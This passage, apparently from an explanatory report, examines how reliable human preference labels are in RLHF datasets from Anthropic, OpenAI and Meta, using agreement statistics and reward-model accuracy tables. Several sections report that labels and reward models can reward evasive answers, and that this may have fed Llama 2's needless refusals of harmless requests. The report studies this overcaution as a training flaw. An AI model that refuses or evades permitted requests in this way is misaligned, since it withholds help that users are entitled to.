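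Their experiments on small models trained on the HH data support this argument, but they don't show how much of the conflict better data would remove.

### How far the labels follow written principles

Anthropic gave its red teamers no list of principles. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, tested whether the labels follow some principles anyway. They used 21 principles from Collective Constitutional AI, a project that sought principles for AI from its users. These include being helpful, avoiding racism and sexism, and protecting free speech. For each red-teaming comparison in the test set, GPT-4o judged which answer, if either, better followed each principle.

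The principles conflicted in only 15% to 20% of comparisons in the HH data and a similar dataset from Peking University. In the rest, either no principle favored an answer, or one or more favored the same answer and none favored the other, which Buyl and colleagues call a consensus. The HH labels went against the consensus 28.9% of the time, and Buyl and colleagues describe such labels as arbitrary.

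That word is too strong for many of these cases, because a consensus can consist of one principle if the other 20 are neutral. If only "be helpful" favors a useful but slightly risky reply over nonsense, a red teamer who correctly marks that reply as more harmful will oppose the consensus. Such cases could be common, since 44.5% of the chosen answers in the audit were failures to answer.

GPT-4o's judgments also come from only one model, so the researchers asked several models to choose between the answers directly and counted how often each opposed the consensus.

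| Source of the choice | Opposed the consensus |
|---|---|
| HH labels | 28.9% |
| Mistral 7B reward model, trained on HH labels | 22.9% |
| Llama 3 8B reward model, trained on HH labels | 21.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3% |
| GPT-4o | 0.65% |

GPT-4o's low rate shows only that its choices were consistent with one another. Unlike the red teamers, the language models could also decline to choose, and the researchers left those cases out, which probably lowered the models' rates.

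The two reward models trained on HH labels opposed the consensus in more than a fifth of cases. Careless clicks would mostly have averaged out in training, which suggests that much of the opposition follows a pattern that a model can learn, such as a shared preference for evasive answers. The evidence is not conclusive, because reward models also make mistakes and GPT-4o may have misapplied some principles.

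For the Peking University dataset, whose creators did list specific kinds of harm, labels opposed the consensus only 14.4% of the time. Clearer guidance may have helped, but the lower rate can't be attributed to guidance alone, because that dataset contains different answers and its labelers judged which answer was better or safer rather than which was more harmful.

When principles conflicted in the HH data, the labels most often matched the principles of rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty. They least often matched those of being helpful, being obedient and protecting free speech. No principle won every time. The red-teaming task would produce this order because it had labelers judge only harm, so the order doesn't show that Anthropic's labelers thought little of free speech.

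The reward models trained on these labels ranked the principles in much the same order as the labels, reversing only 14% and 21% of the possible pairs. Buyl and colleagues then trained language models with those reward models, but the language models' rankings did not move closer to the labels. Llama 3 reversed 71% of the pairs, compared with 69% before this training, and Mistral reversed 44%, compared with 39%. The researchers conclude that a pattern can pass from labels to a reward model without reaching the language model. However, they measured the language models' rankings by asking them to judge other answers, and a model's judgments may differ from the way it writes.

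## Evidence about the unreleased OpenAI and Meta comparisons

The relabeling studies and the searches for shared preferences all needed Anthropic's actual pairs and labels. OpenAI and Meta haven't released theirs, so outsiders can't repeat that work for InstructGPT or Llama 2. They can't count how often InstructGPT's labelers chose a hedged answer over a direct one, or how often Meta's labelers chose a refusal over a safe and useful reply. They also can't tell whether the whole team shared such a preference or whether it came from a few people who labeled many of the comparisons.

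There are two sources of indirect evidence about the unreleased comparisons. OpenAI released comparisons from an earlier project that used a similar method, and Meta reported how well its reward models predicted labelers' choices in other organizations' data.

### OpenAI's summarization comparisons

Stiennon and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained models to summarize Reddit posts. OpenAI hired the labelers through Upwork, Scale AI and Lionbridge. During paid training, labelers immediately learned which summary the researchers had chosen in some comparisons, and why. OpenAI kept the people who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. Without seeing the post, labelers first wrote what they took each summary to mean. They then compared the two summaries on a nine-point scale that also recorded their confidence.

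The release includes much of the information missing from Anthropic's. According to OpenAI, it contains 64,832 comparisons plus evaluation data, and each record includes an anonymous labeler code, a confidence rating and a batch number. In OpenAI's sample record, a driver describes a collision that pushed their car sideways for two or three meters. A model's summary described this as "2-3m damage". The labeler preferred a human-written summary, with a confidence rating of 8.

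Some pairs also have repeated labels because, although OpenAI usually collected one label per comparison, 10% to 20% of each labeler's questions came from a shared pool. In *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Gooding and Mansoor (2023) show one pair with 11 votes for each summary and another in which all 22 votes went to the same summary.

*Diversity Augmentation of Dynamic User Preference Data for Boosting Personalized Text Summarizers* (2025) counts 76 labelers, but Bose and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, found that only 40 of them had judged at least 50 pairs. The active team was therefore about the size of InstructGPT's. These 40 averaged about 4,000 comparisons each, or about 160,000 in total, so Bose and colleagues' count must include evaluation data.

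### Labelers compared with researchers

Stiennon and colleagues reported how often labelers agreed with one another and with researchers. The InstructGPT paper reports only agreement among labelers, and Anthropic's paper reports only agreement between labelers and researchers.

| People compared | Pairs | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Labelers with one another | Training comparisons | 72% |
| Labelers with researchers | Training comparisons | 73% ± 3 |
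| Majority of three labelers with researchers | Training comparisons with enough shared labels | 77% |
| Researchers with one another | Summaries from one early model | 73% ± 4 |
| Labelers with researchers | Summaries from one early model | 77% ± 2 |

The two figures allow a rough test for mistakes that labelers shared and researchers did not. If a labeler is right with probability a, a researcher is right with probability r, and their errors are independent, they agree with probability ar + (1 − a)(1 − r). Labelers who agree with one another 72% of the time are each right 83% of the time. If the researchers' 73% agreement with one another also holds for the training comparisons, each researcher is right 84% of the time. Labelers and researchers should then agree on about 72% or 73% of pairs, and they did.

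If all the labelers made the same mistake on a tenth of the pairs and the researchers did not, labelers could still agree with each other 72% of the time, but their agreement with the researchers would fall to about 65%, well below the reported range. If the mistake affected a twentieth of the pairs, agreement with the researchers would be 69%, which is too close to that range to rule out such a mistake.

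The majority votes also suggest that most of the disagreement in this project behaved like random error. If labelers' errors were independent, a majority of three would be right 92% of the time and would agree with researchers on about 79% of pairs. The actual figure was 77%. The shortfall could come from a small error that labelers shared or from pairs in which neither summary was better.

This is the best evidence from any of OpenAI's early projects that its labelers did not share large errors of their own. It can't reveal errors they shared with the researchers, whose choices they had been shown in training. Researchers agreed with one another about 95% of the time after discussing a comparison. They may have been correcting careless mistakes or talking one another into a common view.

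OpenAI also checked whether labelers' standards changed over time. Most batches included comparisons between summaries from an early model and human-written summaries, and labelers' preference between the two stayed roughly constant. This check would detect a preference that labelers developed during the project, but not one they already had when they started.

Gooding and Mansoor partly checked labelers' agreement against the judgment of outside experts. They trained four reward models on 2,000 comparisons each, selected by how much labelers had agreed, and compared the models' scores with experts' ratings of news summaries. The model trained on the most disputed pairs matched the experts least closely on all four qualities they rated. For factual consistency, its correlation with the experts was 0.29, compared with 0.75 for the model trained on the pairs with the highest agreement. So when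 labelers agreed, they were often responding to something experts also valued. But the correlations are noisy. The other two models were trained on pairs with mixed levels of agreement, and their correlations were 0.69 for pairs chosen at random and 0.35 for pairs chosen to cover a range of agreement.

Before OpenAI screened InstructGPT's labelers for agreement, Stiennon and colleagues tried leaving out the labelers who agreed least with others, and the reward model did not improve. OpenAI had already fired the worst performers by then, so the result suggests only that stricter selection for agreement may gain little once careless labelers are gone.

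### What the labeler codes reveal

If all labelers have the same preferences, knowing who made a comparison won't help predict it. Bose and colleagues tested whether it helps, using data from the 40 active labelers. Their pooled reward model gave an answer the same score for every labeler. Their personalized model learned a few different ways of scoring and estimated how much weight each labeler gave them. They trained both models on comparisons from 20 of the labelers and treated the other 20 as new, giving the personalized model 50 comparisons from each new labeler.

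Xu, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *PerSPL*, using a method that also learns from unlabeled answers. The table shows the percentage of choices each model predicted correctly after training on 150 comparisons per labeler.

| Study and labelers | Pooled model | Personalized model |
|---|---|---|
| Bose and colleagues, all labelers | 63.7% | 66.5% |
| Xu and colleagues, labelers in the training data | 64.4% | 70.9% |
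| Xu and colleagues, newcomers | 65.2% | 70.3% |

OpenAI's labelers probably differed in stable ways, but these gaps may exaggerate how much. The pooled models learned from only about 3,000 comparisons. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, pooled training barely helped, since an existing reward model already predicted 64.5% of the choices without further training. Part of the personalized model's advantage may also come from a better training method. With 72% agreement among labelers, a pooled model's highest possible accuracy is between 72% and 83%, which is above what even the best personalized model achieved.

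A fairer test would give the personalized model shuffled labeler codes. If its accuracy stayed near 71%, something other than the codes would have caused the improvement. If it fell to 65%, the labelers' individual preferences would account for the difference.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, also used this dataset, but their results are not evidence about OpenAI's labelers because they replaced the real choices of the ten busiest labelers with invented ones. In the invented data, seven labelers always preferred the longer summary and three always preferred the shorter. Ordinary training on the pooled choices produced longer summaries. A personalized model learned both preferences so thoroughly that it wrote nothing for the three assigned the shorter preference. The experiment does show why labeler codes matter, because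 the minority's choices looked like noise in the pooled data.

### How far this applies to InstructGPT

OpenAI recruited, selected and advised its labelers in much the same way for its summarization project and InstructGPT. Labelers agreed with one another almost equally often, 72% of the time for summaries and 72.6% for InstructGPT. Both sets of comparisons probably contain similar amounts of random error and some stable differences between individuals, although in the five-group test on InstructGPT's labelers, a reward model lost little accuracy on people whose labels it had not been trained on.

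The summary comparisons are poor evidence about factual errors that InstructGPT's labelers shared. A labeler comparing summaries has the original post on the screen and can find a false statement by reading carefully. An InstructGPT labeler who read an answer about tax law had to know the law or look it up, and one who believed a popular misconception had no source text to check it against. Summaries also give labelers little reason to reward hedging, so the data can't be used to test the suspicion that InstructGPT's labelers rewarded it.

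The labelers may have differed too. Of the 21 summarization labelers who answered a survey, 45% were American and 30% Filipino. Among InstructGPT's respondents, a smaller share were American and several were Bangladeshi. Each survey covered only part of its labeling team.

OpenAI could settle some of these questions without releasing everything. Its researchers calculated agreement rates for InstructGPT, so some of the answers must have had several labels. For another project, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), OpenAI generally gave 5% of tasks to ten labelers each. Releasing customers' prompts might raise privacy problems, but labelers wrote about a fifth of InstructGPT's training prompts. Releasing even a few hundred of those, with repeated labels and anonymous labeler codes, would let outsiders judge the same pairs and measure how often the whole team was wrong.

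### Meta's scores on other organizations' data

No earlier Meta dataset serves the same purpose for Llama 2. The closest thing is a table in which Touvron and colleagues report the percentage of labelers' choices that Meta's two reward models, and some from outside the company, predicted correctly in several sets of comparisons.

| Reward model | Meta helpfulness | Meta safety | Anthropic helpful | Anthropic harmless | OpenAI summaries |
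|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's helpfulness model | 63.2 | 62.8 | 72.0 | 71.0 | 75.5 |
| Meta's safety model | 56.2 | 64.5 | 55.4 | 74.7 | 71.7 |
| Open Assistant | 53.8 | 53.4 | 67.7 | 68.4 | 71.7 |
| SteamSHP-XL | 52.8 | 43.8 | 66.8 | 34.2 | 54.7 |
| GPT-4 | 58.6 | 58.1 | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

Meta's helpfulness model predicted the choices of Anthropic's labelers more accurately than those of Meta's own labelers (72.0% versus 63.2%), as did its safety model (74.7% versus 64.5%). These figures are not evidence that Anthropic's labels were more reliable.

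Meta's pairs were probably harder than Anthropic's. Anthropic left out the weakest preferences, while Meta kept its "negligibly better" pairs, on which the helpfulness model was 54.7% accurate. Removing those pairs would raise the model's accuracy on Meta's helpfulness test from 63.2% to about 65% if they made up a fifth of the test, or to 72%, the same as on Anthropic's data, if they made up half.

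GPT-4's scores fit this explanation. It was not trained on any of these comparisons, yet it came within 5 points of Meta's helpfulness model on Meta's own helpfulness test and within 7 points of the safety model on the safety test. If Meta's labelers had strong preferences that others did not share, a model trained on their choices should have had a larger advantage. But OpenAI trained GPT-4 partly on comparisons from its own labelers, so a preference that both companies' labelers shared would not have widened the gap.

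The tests on Anthropic's data also did not measure performance on unfamiliar labelers, because both of Meta's models were trained partly on public comparisons. The safety model's training data included all of Anthropic's harmless set, so its 74.7% accuracy on that set shows how well a model can predict the set's labels after training on them.

A more basic problem is that predictable labels aren't necessarily correct, so a reward model can score higher on worse labels. Suppose one project's labelers all mislabel the same 20% of pairs and err at random on 20% of the rest. A reward model that learns their habits perfectly will predict 84% of their choices, although only 64% of the labels are right. Another project's labelers share no mistakes but err at random on 30% of pairs. The best possible reward model will predict 70% of their choices, and 70% of the labels are right.

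Anthropic's harmless comparisons could be a real case of this. SteamSHP-XL, a public reward model from the researchers behind a dataset of Reddit users' preferences, predicted only 34.2% of those labels, far worse than guessing. It evidently scored the answer labeled worse higher about two times in three. We would expect this if the more harmful answer was often also more responsive and many of the "better" answers were confused or evasive. A model trained on this data can learn to favor evasion and score well, whether or not evasion was a good response.

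Touvron and colleagues write that, other things being equal, a more accurate reward model directly improves the chat model, because ranking two answers is an unambiguous task. That holds only to the extent that the labelers were right. They also found that accuracy was still rising as they added comparisons, but this would happen whether the reward model was getting better at recognizing good answers or its labelers' tastes.

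### How Anthropic's comparisons could have influenced Llama 2

Meta's reuse of Anthropic's data could have carried errors from Anthropic's model into Meta's, most directly through the safety reward model, whose training data included about 44,000 of Anthropic's comparisons. Those would make up 31% of the safety data if Meta had collected 100,000 safety comparisons of its own, and 8% if it had collected 500,000.

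Meta started training its reward models on public datasets while it was still collecting its own comparisons. If those early reward models helped select or train the first chat models, other companies' labelers also influenced the answers that Meta's labelers later compared.

Some errors would transfer better than others. The answers in Anthropic's harmless data average 46 tokens, while those in Meta's data average 234. Many of the short ones are nonsense or failures to understand the question, which Llama 2 would seldom have written. If a reward model wrongly scored "I don't understand" above a rude reply, that error would therefore rarely have mattered. An error tied to the prompt is more likely to have transferred. If the reward model learned from Anthropic's data to favor evasive answers whenever a user mentions a certain ethnic group or an alarming word, it could also favor a long and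 fluent refusal by Llama 2.

Meta's own comparisons would have corrected some of this, since its labelers often chose between two safe answers. Touvron and colleagues kept the public data because they thought it could help the reward models handle new kinds of answers and make them harder to exploit. Both reasons are sensible. There is no direct evidence that Anthropic's comparisons caused any of Llama 2's needless refusals. Meta could test this by retraining the safety reward model without Anthropic's comparisons and counting refusals of harmless requests.

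Besides Anthropic's data, Meta used 176,625 of OpenAI's summarization comparisons, a count that evidently includes evaluation data. The labelers who made those comparisons, and who serve as a stand-in for InstructGPT's labelers, therefore also helped train Llama 2's reward models.

### What developers have disclosed since

Later documents add little that would help outsiders check the comparisons. In documents on six model families up to 2025, Chalkidis found that developers usually described the form of the task, such as choosing between two answers, but said little about how they selected and trained labelers. They also rarely explained what labelers should do when helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted. OpenAI's GPT-4 report mentions additional comparisons, without saying how many, and synthetic comparisons that models helped to produce. Google's first Gemini report says the company considered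 diversity of age, gender and ethnicity for certain data projects, but it isn't clear whether these included comparisons. Chalkidis found no figure for the number of comparisons Google collected.

Meta reported in 2024 that Llama 3's labelers could edit the answer they chose to improve it, so some comparisons ranked an edited answer above the chosen one and the chosen one above the rejected one. Anthropic had offered an editing option in 2022. Edits are useful because they show what a labeler thought was wrong. If labelers often chose an answer with a dead link and then deleted the link, they had noticed the problem and preferred the answer for other reasons. If they left the link in, they had probably missed the problem. But an edit can also add a mistake that labelers share, and the reward model will then learn to prefer it.

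Some newer public datasets collect several labels for each pair, and the successors to InstructGPT and Llama 2 could do the same. This is worthwhile even with a small, carefully chosen team. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) found large differences in estimated reliability among the small group who labeled HelpSteer2.

Its successor, HelpSteer3 (2025), collects three to five labels per item and keeps the three that agree most. Dropping outliers removes careless mistakes. If five independent labelers are each right 75% of the time, their majority is right 90% of the time. But the rule makes agreement among the remaining labels a nearly useless measure of quality. When five people choose between two answers, at least three must pick the same one, so the three labels kept would be unanimous even if everyone had flipped a coin. A finer rating scale weakens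 this effect but doesn't remove it. The rule can also discard evidence of a shared error. If three labelers believe a popular misconception and two know better, the dataset keeps only the three wrong labels.
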